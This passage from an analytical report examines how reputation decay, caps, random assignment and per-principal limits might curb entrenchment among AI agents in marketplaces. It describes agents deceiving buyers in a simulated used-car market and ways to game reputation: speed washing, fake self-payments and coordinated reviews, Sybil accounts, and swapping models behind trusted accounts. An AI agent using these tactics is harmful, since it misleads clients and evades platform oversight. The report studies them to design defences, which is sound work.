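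Once a drug's patents have expired, any company can make it, whereas a legislator's seat passes to one successor. The former patent holder keeps the money it has earned, its brand and its expertise, and may have newer patents on improved versions, but it can no longer stop rivals from copying the original.

### Free renewal, costly renewal and fixed expiry

Suppose a marketplace gives three AI agents places at the top of its list. A place earns the first agent 300 credits a year, the second 10,000 and the third 100,000. The first year is free, and each agent will renew for another year if the fee is less than its place earns.

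| Rule | Agent earning 300 | Agent earning 10,000 | Agent earning 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free renewal | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Fee of 1,000 a year | 1 year | No limit | No limit |
| Fee that starts at 1,000 and doubles each year | 1 year | 5 years | 8 years |
| Fixed expiry after 5 years | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |

Free renewal removes only holders who have left or forget to renew, and software rarely misses a renewal. A flat fee is worse for competition in one respect, because it removes the weakest agent and leaves the two strongest. The doubling fee eventually removes every agent, and one that earns ten times as much keeps its place for only three more years. US patent renewal fees also roughly double with each payment, but they stop after the third and are tiny compared with what a valuable patent earns.

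A high fee for keeping a place is a reasonable test if the place earns more because the agent serves its clients better, but if it earns more because the agent can keep rivals out, the fee favours the holder with the most market power. Fixed expiry avoids this problem but removes good and bad holders alike. A shareholder vote, like the retention votes in Polkadot's Fellowship, can distinguish between them, but only if the voters are independent.

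### What the clock is attached to

Legislative term limits work because officials can tell whether a candidate has served before. A person cannot return as somebody else or hold the same seat through several copies. Even a lifetime ban would do little to limit an AI agent that could continue under a new identity. The limit would have to apply to the agent's principal, and experience with political parties suggests that an organisation can keep a position while the individuals who fill it change.

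Sunsets triggered by a founder's death also depend on a human lifespan, so an AI agent might never trigger one. A sunset with a fixed date avoids this problem because it applies to the shares however long the founder lasts, but the renewal vote still requires someone to identify which shareholders are independent of the founder.

Patent terms depend least on who the holder is. A patent expires on the same day even if its owner sells it to another company, including one the owner secretly controls. A marketplace could similarly fix the end date of exclusive licences, top listings or committee seats when it creates them. Transfers and copies would not extend the date. The marketplace would still have to decide who could receive the next licence, because an agent that won every new one would remain in control.

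## How could AI agents escape decay?

An AI agent could escape decay by renewing its influence at almost no cost, by splitting or replacing its identity, or by buying assets that the decay rule does not cover. A rule applied to each account separately also does not account for a principal who controls many of them, and whoever sets the rate of decay has power under any such rule. The best evidence concerns fake activity and fake reviews, which researchers have measured on live blockchain networks. Reputation does not decay on any of these networks, so applying the findings to a decay rule requires inference.

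### Renewal is cheap for software

Renewing influence makes sense whenever the influence is worth more than the money and effort renewal takes. Software that runs all day anyway can do one more small job or make one more payment for little more than the fee.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes a strategy it calls "speed washing". An agent builds a good record within hours by completing many small jobs, then uses that record to win one valuable contract. Decay would not prevent this, because the record is still new when the agent uses it.

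Payments through the x402 protocol show how little money it can take to generate activity. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million of these payments in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*. The payments were worth $44.1 million and were made on a blockchain network called Base between September 2025 and June 2026. About 21 per cent were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64 per cent stayed within groups of linked wallets. In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent 98 per cent of the money back to the account that had funded the wallets.

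The network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each, and the companies that forward the payments covered them. If one payment a day were enough to renew an agent's reputation in a marketplace, the fees for a year of fake payments would be less than $1.

Reviews are just as cheap on ERC-8004, the draft standard for agent registries. Xiong and colleagues collected every review on three networks up to 13 May 2026.

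| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Median cost of posting a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

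Reviewers do not have to show that they have hired the agent. The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but they can do so from another wallet. On every network, at least 98.7 per cent of reviews had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The median rated agent needed only one more top rating to reach an average of 90. The registry sets almost no limit on the size of a score, so a single extreme review could reduce the most-reviewed agent's average, 99.9 across 1,552 reviews, to zero.

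Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who first put money into each reviewer's wallet and grouping reviewers with the same funder. A shared funder does not prove that one person controls the wallets because, as Ling and colleagues point out, a company that manages wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account. But some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. In one case on Base, 80 wallets with the same funder each gave top marks to ten agents, and 79 of them then did nothing more.

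The registries have kept growing. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 reviews on 26 networks in August 2026.

Decay could make fake reviews more effective. If the weight of every review halved every three months, an honest agent would need a steady supply of real clients to keep its record, while a dishonest one could post 100 new reviews on Base each quarter for 27 cents. Each new fake review would count for more than an older genuine one.

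The best response is to renew reputation only when an independent client has paid for real work. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every review refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Someone must then check the proof, because on Base, 92.6 per cent of the reviews that declared a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reviews with no evidence.

A marketplace that handles payments can check them itself, and its commission makes fake jobs expensive. At a 5 per cent commission, faking $10,000 of work would cost $500. Neither the checks nor the commission would stop an agent from renewing its reputation by doing real work around the clock.

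### Identities can be split, abandoned or sold

Whether splitting a holding reduces decay depends on how the decay rule treats accounts of different sizes. Suppose a principal has 1,000 credits and can keep them in one account or spread them equally over ten.

| Rule | Loss with one account | Loss with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of every balance | 100 | 100 |
| 20% of anything above 100 credits | 180 | 0 |
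| Cap of 100 credits per account | 900 | 0 |
| 20% of anything above 100 credits, plus a fee of 20 per account | 200 | 200 |

A principal can escape a progressive rate or a cap entirely by dividing its money among enough accounts, but proportional decay takes the same total however the money is divided.

The last rule removes the gain from splitting, but its fee also cancels the advantage that the progressive rate gave to small holders. The large holder now loses exactly 20 per cent, as under a proportional charge, while a newcomer with 50 credits loses 20 of them, or 40 per cent.

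A related result concerns Bitcoin, which rewards the owners of the computers that maintain its ledger, on average in proportion to their computing power. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proves that this is the only reward rule that treats all accounts alike, pays out the whole reward and gives nobody a reason to split or pool their computers, provided that owners care only about their average reward.

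Other rules reward either splitting power across accounts or pooling it. Suppose two owners have equal power and each account's reward is proportional to the square root of its power. If one owner splits their power equally among four accounts, their share of the reward rises from a half to two thirds. Now suppose rewards are proportional to the square of power, and two owners with one unit each face a rival with two. Together they receive a third of the reward if they stay separate and half if they merge.

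The theorem concerns rewards, but the same difficulty applies to decay. If a platform cannot tell who owns which accounts, applying a higher decay rate to large holders gives them a reason to split their holdings across several accounts.

A principal can also abandon an identity once its reputation is poor and return under a new name, like the thief in Gatta and colleagues' model. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested this in a simulated used-car market with 12 AI sellers and 12 AI buyers. Over 50 rounds, one principal secretly controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. Accounts that look independent but share a controller are called Sybil identities.

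A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten, so older votes stopped counting. Whenever a dishonest seller's score fell below 0.3, the principal replaced that seller with a new one whose score started at 0.8.

With three dishonest sellers, the principal earned less than 5 per cent of all revenue. With nine, it controlled 75 per cent of sellers but earned only 10 to 17 per cent of revenue, depending on whether the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. Buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud, but they also bought less, and bids fell from about ten a round to six.

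Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputation scores, while dishonest ones averaged 0.4 to 0.5, but the buyers did not consistently take the difference into account. When Karten and colleagues told Gemini buyers to compare each listing's price, description and reputation, the revenue share of six dishonest sellers fell by about 30 per cent.

The researchers ran each setting only three times. They did not test permanent ratings or a principal who could not replace sellers, so the results do not show how much the ten-vote window or the new identities helped the fraud. The starting score of 0.8 probably mattered, because it put each replacement well above the average for dishonest sellers. A lower starting score would make replacement less attractive, but it would also hold back honest newcomers, whom decay is supposed to help.

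An agent's identity can also be sold. ERC-8004 makes each identity a transferable token and files reviews under the agent's number, so a buyer gets the reviews with the token. A marketplace could reset the record at every transfer, but this would miss the sale of a company that owns an account. It would also affect the many transfers that are innocent. For example, an account linked to a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

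### Does an AI agent have a stable identity?

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation cannot work for agents built on language models, even if nobody splits or sells an account. Reputation requires somebody who persists, suffers from penalties and cannot easily become someone else. An agent is made of replaceable parts, including its model, instructions, tools and memory. Registries identify the account that contains these parts, but the parts determine how the agent behaves.

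A principal can put a different model behind a well-rated account, or copy a trusted agent and change the copy. Hu and colleagues add that punishment does not teach the agent anything lasting, because its model stays fixed while it works and its operator can erase its memory. They conclude that society should monitor agents and restrict what they can do in advance, instead of rating them afterwards.

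Choosing a better half-life would achieve little if the reputation score still described an account and not the agent behind it.

The argument about identity is strong, but the one about punishment goes too far. A bad rating can steer clients away and cost the principal money, whether or not the agent learns from it. Hu and colleagues reply that responsibility becomes harder to trace as agents delegate to other agents, and that some agents may have no principal at all. That is a serious problem for the future, but most agents today have a person or company behind them. Agents can also react to consequences while they have the information, as AI merchants did in a study by Yang and colleagues when a note prompted them to reconsider what had hurt their sales.

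Hu and colleagues also mention RepuNet, a reputation system that worked in simulations where agents kept stable identities. This suggests that the difficulty comes from open markets where accounts are easy to create and changes to agents can be hidden, and that a marketplace could reduce it.

One proposal is to tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its parts, so that any change triggers a new assessment and resets its reputation. Old reviews would then disappear when they stopped describing the agent, whereas decay removes them by age alone. Deciding which changes should count is hard. If correcting one line of instructions erased a good record, principals would have a reason to leave mistakes in place, but if only a new model counted, they could change everything else about the agent and keep its reputation.

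Another approach is to limit what fake identities can gain instead of trying to eliminate them. In Zhang, Luo and Kate's *AgentValve* (2026), agents extend each other limited amounts of trust, measured in money. A payment goes through only if chains of trust connect the buyer to the seller with enough unused capacity to cover it. A good or neutral review frees the capacity that the payment used for later payments, while a bad one removes it permanently.

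If honest agents extend a total of 20 credits of trust to a group of fraudulent sellers, honest buyers will never have more than 20 credits at risk with the group at one time, even if it creates thousands of identities that vouch for each other. This limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. False complaints could also use up the trust between honest agents, so the system limits this damage to a fixed multiple of what the attackers have paid honest sellers.

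AgentValve costs about 4 to 21 cents per payment. The x402 payments that Jin and colleagues recorded on Base over 30 days averaged about 5 cents, so the system would suit larger purchases better. It limits losses from fraud but doesn't cap any agent's market share, so an agent that many others trust could still take most of the trade.

### Wealth can move into assets that do not decay

An agent could escape decay by exchanging its credits for assets that keep their value. Keynes objected to decaying money on these grounds, since a charge on holding one asset gives people a reason to hold another. Suppose an agent earns 10,000 credits a month and its balance loses 10 per cent a month. If it saves everything, it will have about 92,000 credits after two years and can never have more than 100,000. If it spends each credit on lasting assets as soon as it earns it, after two years it will own 240,000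 credits' worth and have no balance left to decay.

The assets most useful to an AI agent differ in how long they last:

| Asset | What it provides | How it loses value without a decay rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Faster or cheaper work | Newer chips overtake it |
| Data about customers | Better guesses about what they want | Slowly, as customers change |
| Long-term contracts | Guaranteed work | They end on a set date, unless both sides renew |
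| Shares in companies | Income and votes | They may not lose value at all |

Money can also buy reputation. If balances keep their value while reviews lose weight over time, an agent with savings can keep paying for new reviews indefinitely, and at the prices on Base they would cost it very little.

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI agents move wealth in this way. The nearest evidence concerns the companies that supply them. In the opinion piece *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) argues that Google, Meta and Microsoft have lasting advantages in capital, personal data and distribution. He lists 29 Google products, including Android, Chrome and Gmail, and 18 Microsoft products connected to their AI assistants. A rule that made the assistants' ratings fade would leave all these advantages in place.

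Moving wealth out of a decaying balance can be useful. An agent that buys faster computers may serve its clients better, and Gesell wanted people to invest their money instead of hoarding it. It becomes a concern when the agent buys assets that keep rivals out, such as an exclusive contract with the only supplier of some data. A marketplace can limit the length of contracts signed under its own rules, and it can issue credits that agents cannot sell. It has no authority over hardware or shares that an agent's principal owns elsewhere, so only a government could apply decay to those.

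### Separate accounts can hide one controller

If a market has 100 accounts of equal size, its Herfindahl index is 0.01. If one principal secretly controls 40 of them, the true figure is about 0.17. That principal's share would stay at 40% if all the accounts decayed at the same rate.

The x402 payments show how large this error can be. The 112 most active paying wallets made half of the payments on Base, but when Ling and colleagues grouped the wallets by operator, they found that just three operators accounted for half.

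The companies that forward the payments also look more competitive than they are, because one company can use many addresses. The Herfindahl index is 0.03 when calculated across their 129 addresses. But one company forwards 63.5 per cent of the payments, so the index by company must be at least 0.40. Nine of the addresses each have a share between 3.24 and 3.26 per cent, which suggests that one operator spreads its traffic evenly among them.

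Ownership figures for registered agents can mislead in either direction:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient for agents per wallet | 0.733 | 0.133 | 0.708 |
| Share of agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

Some large holders only keep identities on behalf of others. On Base, for example, a contract run by the project Olas holds 605 identities, each linked to a different service. This makes ownership look more concentrated than it is.

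BNB Smart Chain may have the opposite problem. It looks by far the most equal of the three networks, but Xiong and colleagues found that 49,187 registered agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain, shared the same description of a trading agent. Many separate customers may have used the same template, or a few principals may have registered agents from thousands of wallets. The Gini coefficient cannot distinguish between these explanations.

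Agents with different owners may also depend on the same model. According to Hu and colleagues, most of the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. If three providers each supplied a third of 1,000 equal, independent agents, the Herfindahl index would be 0.001 by agent and 0.33 by provider. A provider can raise its prices, change how its customers' agents behave or cut them off, even though it does not own its customers' earnings. Making the agents' balances decay would not weaken this power.

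Colville fears that one or a few providers will dominate personal agents. They could then charge merchants high commissions and steer people's purchases towards partners and advertisers. His article does not give market shares. Since mid-2026 at least six companies have released personal agents, so people have alternatives. He accepts that the danger is smaller where users can easily switch, so it is important that they can take their data and settings with them.

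The best defense against accounts with a common owner is to add them together before applying any rule. Xiong and colleagues recommend grouping reviewers by source of funds or by verified identity, limiting the influence of each group, and banning reviews from any wallet in the owner's group.

Grouping by source of funds will produce errors. Thousands of unrelated customers of one wallet company could share a single limit, while a principal with several sources of money could escape notice. Verified identities would be more reliable, but they would end the open access that lets anyone register an agent.

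### Whoever sets the rate gains power

The choice of half-life can decide who leads a market. Suppose the operator of a marketplace also owns a translation agent with 200 new reviews, and its main rival has 1,000 reviews that are two years old. With a half-life of one year, the rival's reviews count as much as 250 new ones, so the rival stays ahead. With a half-life of six months, they count as much as about 63. The operator can put its own agent first by choosing any half-life below about ten months, and it can defend that choice as a way to prevent entrenchment.

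A marketplace operator whose own agents already rank highest because of old reviews would prefer reputation to have a long half-life. Whatever the half-life, the operator's own influence does not decay, because it keeps its commission income, its data on every transaction and its right to change the rules.

Nobody appears to have documented an operator adjusting a decay rate to favour its own AI agents. On the Internet Computer, the founding organisation's share of votes rose after a lapse rule took effect, but voters had approved that rule. The evidence is better that only a few companies run the systems agents would depend on. Ling and colleagues found that the largest company forwarding x402 payments handled 63.5 per cent of them on Base and 67.7 per cent on Solana, another blockchain.

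An operator can reduce its power by publishing the formula, announcing changes long in advance and making the dated reviews public. Clients could then recalculate the scores using whatever half-life they choose, or competing services could do it for them. A service called Helixa already ignores the ERC-8004 registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. But many people will accept whichever score the marketplace shows them first, so the operator's choice of default would still matter.

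Measures against fake identities also give power to whoever runs them. To limit each principal's influence, someone has to decide which accounts belong to it. AgentValve depends on a set of accounts that its designers trust from the start, and a new seller has to pay a fee to get its first link from one of them. Whoever decides which accounts are grouped or trusted can shut a rival out completely, which is a greater power than setting a half-life.

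## What has been proposed for AI agents, and how does decay compare with caps and taxes?

Some proposals for limiting the influence of AI agents include decay, but no published experiment appears to compare the same market of AI agents with and without it. In simple calculations, a cap cuts a leader's share much faster than decay does, and decay works best when the platform also assigns some jobs at random. A principal can weaken most of the proposed rules by spreading its work over several accounts, so the platform has to count those accounts together.

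### Fading votes and fading records

The most direct proposal is in Chaffer's *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*. Each agent would have a digital credential that records its certificates and conduct and that it cannot sell. It would stake such credentials as a deposit before doing risky work. Its voting weight would depend on the size of its stake and on its usefulness, measured by, for example, task success, energy efficiency and ethical audits. Chaffer asks whether a stake should gradually lose voting weight if the agent stops contributing, until the agent completes a task or passes an audit. A cap would limit how much any one agent could stake for votes, and large holders might lose proportionally more for misconduct.

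Chaffer gives no half-life for the decay and no size for the cap, and calls the framework "purely theoretical". Two details could weaken it. An agent that already wins most of the tasks would renew its votes without extra effort. Agents could also lease their credentials. A delivery fleet, for example, could pay to operate under a logistics agent's safety certificate. The logistics agent would remain liable, but it could extend its reputation over many businesses without selling it.

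*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate record for each type of work an agent does. In its example, one agent has done 500 debugging jobs, 92 per cent of them successfully, and ten security audits checked only by automated scanners. A newer agent has done 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits checked by experts, so it would get the next important audit. Within each record, recent jobs and jobs with stricter checks would count for more.

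Separate records would stop a leader in one market from using its reputation to take over another. However, agents with good reputations would get more access to data and tools, which could help them stay ahead. Chishti and colleagues do not specify how quickly old jobs should lose weight, and they have not tested the design. They suggest that newcomers could put down larger deposits, start with low-risk tasks or do demonstration work, but do not say which combination would work best.

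### AgentCity: reputation that raises pay

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) is a design for a blockchain economy in which agents write the rules for each project, software enforces them and people settle disputes. Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. After each job, the system updates it by exponential weighting, giving the old reputation a weight of w and the latest performance a weight of 1 − w. People choose w, and agents cannot change it. Money is not in the formula, so an agent cannot buy reputation directly. Each new job reduces the weight of earlier ones, which is a form of decay. But an idle agent's reputation does not change, so a former leader could return after years away with its score intact.

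A good reputation helps an agent win jobs. The system chooses between bids by this score:

0.6 × reputation × skill match + 0.4 × (1 − price / budget)

Suppose a job has a budget of 100 credits, and two agents have exactly the right skills. The leader has a reputation of 0.9 and bids 80, which gives it a score of 0.62. A newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 has to bid less than 20 to beat that score.

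Reputation also multiplies an agent's pay, by between 0.75 for the worst reputation and 1.25 for the best. The leader would receive 96 credits for its bid of 80, before fees, while the newcomer would receive less than 20. Ruan and Zhang expect good work to build a "self-reinforcing advantage" that helps agents specialise, but the same process could make a few agents dominant.

Two features limit this. The first is that the score has a maximum, so a long history adds little. If w is 0.9, a newcomer that does perfect work goes from 0.5 to above 0.9 in 16 jobs, though it may have to win the first few at very low prices. The second is a limit on concentration, based on the Herfindahl index of completed tasks. According to Ruan and Zhang, it stops any one agent from taking more than about 63 per cent of the work. But it would let three agents share all the work equally, because their index would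 be 0.33 and the limit is at least 0.4.

AgentCity calculates the index by agent, so a principal could stay under the limit by running several. It records the person responsible for each agent, so it could calculate the index by principal instead. Votes on project rules have the same problem because each agent has one vote regardless of its reputation. A principal with 20 agents would have 20 votes, though it would have to pay a deposit for each. AgentCity also flags agents whose rankings of the proposals are too similar, and delays a proposal if a suspected bloc holds a critical share of the votes. Ruan and Zhang accept that this check may miss small groups and groups that coordinate only on important votes.

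Ruan and Zhang have so far published results only from small pilot studies with five agents. Their main experiment will have 200 agents and 200 rounds, and will remove 20 agents with high reputations halfway through. They plan to calculate the Gini coefficient of reputation in every round. The experiment will compare four systems of government, but none of the comparisons changes w, so it will not show the effect of decay.

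### Equal budgets and limited trust

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each user the same amount of a special currency at the start, instead of shrinking large holdings later. The users' agents would use the currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority for urgent tasks. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered an auction fair if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

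The platform would issue new credits from time to time. An agent could outbid its rivals by saving ten weeks' credits and spending them all at once, unless the credits decayed or expired like the computing credits discussed earlier.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly. They also suggest checking that each share goes to a different human, for example through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for each other. Limits on exchanging the currency for ordinary money would also help, because agents could not then keep their savings outside the system. The proposal is untested, and the paper recommends small, supervised trials.

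AgentValve, the payment system in which agents extend each other limited amounts of trust, has had more testing. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two simple systems, one that adds up good reviews and one that adds up the value of past sales. Under the simple systems, buyers could lose 10,000 times as much when there were 10,000 fake identities as when there was one, while AgentValve's limit on losses stayed the same.

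Trust does not decay in AgentValve. Each time a buyer gives a good review, its trust in the seller rises by the value of the payment, so an established seller can accept larger payments than a new one. A newcomer can buy some initial trust for a nonrefundable fee equal to the amount of trust.

The system also needs a dense network. When Zhang and colleagues built a network from real Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links, at most half of the payments they tried succeeded. Nearly all succeeded in a simulated network with 8,192 accounts and six links from each. If trust faded, old sellers would lose some of their advantage, but a sparse network would lose links it needs. The limit applies only to money at risk at one time. If buyers fail to report a fraud before the deadline, the system restores the seller's capacity and the seller can defraud them again.

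### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it limits | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Influence from the past | Accurate old information disappears | The leader keeps renewing |
| Cap | One holder's share | Clients cannot always use the best agent | The holder opens more accounts |
| Saturating score | The advantage of a very long record | Experienced agents look alike | Buyers still choose the highest score |
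| Redistributed charge | Differences in wealth | Agents that invest well have less to invest | Wealth moves into other assets |
| Reserved demand | The leader's hold on new work | Some clients get a worse agent | Fake newcomers take the reserved jobs |
| Limit per principal | The total across linked accounts | Users have to identify themselves | Owners hide behind other people or companies |

A saturating score rises quickly at first and then levels off. For example, an agent with r reviews could have a score of r / (r + 50). Ten reviews would give it 0.17, 50 would give it 0.5, and 910 would give it 0.95.

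*Reputation and Pricing Dynamics in Online Markets* (2021) shows how a market can lock in without such a limit. In its model, a seller's reputation is its weighted share of all completed sales. Once the leader is far enough ahead of the second-best seller, it can charge a monopoly price and still attract every buyer. Its reputation then approaches 1 and everyone else's approaches 0. Equal decay would not help, because it would leave the shares unchanged. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (2019) also describes strong lock-in, in a model where each contest raises the winner's reputation and lowers the loser's.

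Suppose a leading translator has 910 reviews and nine rivals have ten each. Buyers choose translators in proportion to their reviews, or to their scores if they have them, so without any rule the leader gets 91 per cent of new jobs. The table shows the immediate effect of each rule. In the last column, the same principal has earned its 910 reviews through nine accounts of equal size.

| Rule | Leader's share of new jobs, one account | Leader's share of new jobs, nine accounts |
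|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| Halve everyone's reviews | 91% | 91% |
| Take 10% of everyone's reviews and share them out equally | 83% | 87% |
| Assign 20% of jobs at random | 75% | 83% |
| Saturating score | 39% | 80% |
| Cap of 30% per account | 30% | 91% |
| Cap of 30% per principal | 30% | 30% |

The cap per account works best against an honest leader but has no effect on a leader with nine accounts. The saturating score also loses most of its effect against nine accounts. Only the cap per principal works equally well in both cases, as long as the platform can find out who owns the accounts.

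The strongest rules can also harm clients most. Suppose the leader does 90 per cent of its jobs well and its rivals only 70 per cent. A 30 per cent cap moves 61 of every 100 jobs to the rivals, so about 12 more are done badly. Assigning a fifth of jobs at random moves about 16, so about three more are done badly. If the rivals are as good as the leader, neither rule harms clients.

Decay has no immediate effect, but it makes random assignment work faster. If the platform assigns a fifth of jobs at random and reviews are permanent, it takes about another 31,000 jobs to halve the gap between the leader's share of reviews and an equal share. If decay keeps the total weight of reviews at about 1,000, halving the gap takes about 3,500 jobs.

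These figures would change if buyers always chose the agent with the highest score. The saturating score would then have no effect, because 0.95 is still higher than 0.17. *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (2019) simulated buyers who chose in proportion to reputation, buyers who always took the top supplier, and buyers who chose at random among suppliers above a threshold. A platform could use the third method by listing every agent above a certain score in random order. That would protect clients from the worst agents without sending all the work to one.

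### How to choose a half-life

A half-life should be long enough for good agents to prove themselves, but short enough for clients to notice when an agent gets worse. Suppose one translator does 90 per cent of its jobs well and another does 80 per cent. If clients compare their averages over 50 jobs each, they will rank the two correctly about 92 per cent of the time. If the marketplace considers this good enough, an agent needs 50 jobs to prove itself.

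Decay limits how much evidence a record can hold. If the latest job has a weight of λ in the score, even a very long record is only as reliable as a plain average of this many jobs:

(2 − λ) / λ

This is roughly 2.9 times the half-life, measured in jobs. If the better translator suddenly starts doing only 60 per cent of its jobs well, its expected score stays above its rival's for as long as the last column of the table shows.

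| Half-life | Half-life at 10 jobs a month | Record is as reliable as | Chance that the worse translator ranks first | Jobs until a declining leader falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 jobs | 2 weeks | 14 jobs | 22% | 3 |
| 10 jobs | 1 month | 29 jobs | 14% | 6 |
| 17 jobs | 7 weeks | 49 jobs | 8% | 10 |
| 50 jobs | 5 months | 144 jobs | 1% | 30 |
| 100 jobs | 10 months | 289 jobs | Less than 0.1% | 59 |

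With a half-life of five jobs, the worse translator ranks first more than a fifth of the time. Completing more jobs cannot fix this, because the record never becomes more reliable than a record of 14 jobs without decay. A half-life of 17 jobs is the shortest that meets the marketplace's standard.

Newcomers benefit from a shorter half-life. After 50 jobs, a newcomer has 87 per cent of the maximum evidence an agent can have if the half-life is 17 jobs, and 50 per cent if it is 50 jobs. If records are permanent, the newcomer has 5 per cent as much evidence as an established agent that has done 1,000 jobs. A half-life between 17 and 50 jobs therefore seems reasonable for this market. Deterring large frauds would still require a deposit, since a bad review would fade too soon to deter them.

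A half-life measured in weeks would affect agents very differently depending on how often they work. With a half-life of seven weeks, a specialist that does one job a month would have a record worth about five jobs, while an agent that does 1,000 a month would have one worth nearly 5,000. Keeping separate records for each type of work, as Chishti and colleagues propose, would make the problem worse. A translator that does ten jobs a month, split equally among five types of document, would have a record worth only about ten jobs for each type.

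The marketplace could avoid this by measuring the half-life in jobs and adding a slower decay for agents that stop working. But it should not let an idle agent's record fall to zero. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an agent with no record attracts no work, so it can never produce new evidence. They therefore give new identities a small positive record, and a returning agent would need one too.

### An experiment with AI agents

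The labour market of 25 agents that Liu and colleagues built would be a good place to test decay, because its code and data are public. The central experiment would need four versions:

| Version | Reputation | Jobs that the platform assigns at random |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Permanent | None |
| Decay only | Half-life of 17 jobs | None |
| Random assignment only | Permanent | 10% |
| Both | Half-life of 17 jobs | 10% |

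Buyers should see both an agent's average rating and the amount of recent evidence behind it, so they can tell when a good rating is old. Researchers could then add versions with a saturating score, a redistributed charge on balances and a cap of 20 per cent of jobs per principal. In each version, they could also let one principal control five accounts to see how much of the effect remains.

At the start, the researchers would give five randomly chosen agents 50 unearned good reviews. Any advantage from these reviews would be luck, so the experiment could separate accumulated advantage from skill. Halfway through, they would secretly move the leading agent to a weaker model and add two capable newcomers. They should switch off Liu and colleagues' rule that removes the poorest agent and copies the richest, because the copies start without a reputation and would confuse the results.

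The runs would have to be much longer than before. In the original experiment, an average agent completed about 26 jobs in 24 rounds, which is only 1.5 half-lives. The longest run so far had 48 rounds, and a run of 200 would give an average agent more than 200 jobs. One task can take up to 15 minutes, but long runs would take less time than this suggests because the system saves results and reuses them when an agent with the same type of model and skills gets the same task.

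The researchers should measure:

- **Concentration:** the leading agent's share of jobs and profits, and the Herfindahl index by principal.
- **Entrenchment:** how long the five agents with unearned reviews keep more than their fair share of work, compared with equally capable agents.
- **Quality:** the average quality of work, and how many jobs the weakened leader wins before buyers leave it.
- **Access:** how many jobs the newcomers complete before they earn as much as established agents of similar ability.
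- **Total wealth:** whether the market as a whole becomes poorer.

Each version would need at least ten runs with different random seeds. Total wealth varied by about 6 per cent between Liu and colleagues' three main runs, but concentration may vary more. They ran each variation on the market only once.

The most important comparison is between random assignment alone and random assignment with decay. If decay shortens the unearned advantage without lowering the quality of work, that would be the first direct evidence that decay can reduce entrenchment among AI agents. If agents with unearned reviews lose their lead just as quickly under permanent records, decay has no added benefit in this market. If agents with better models also lose work to agents with weaker models, the half-life is probably too short.
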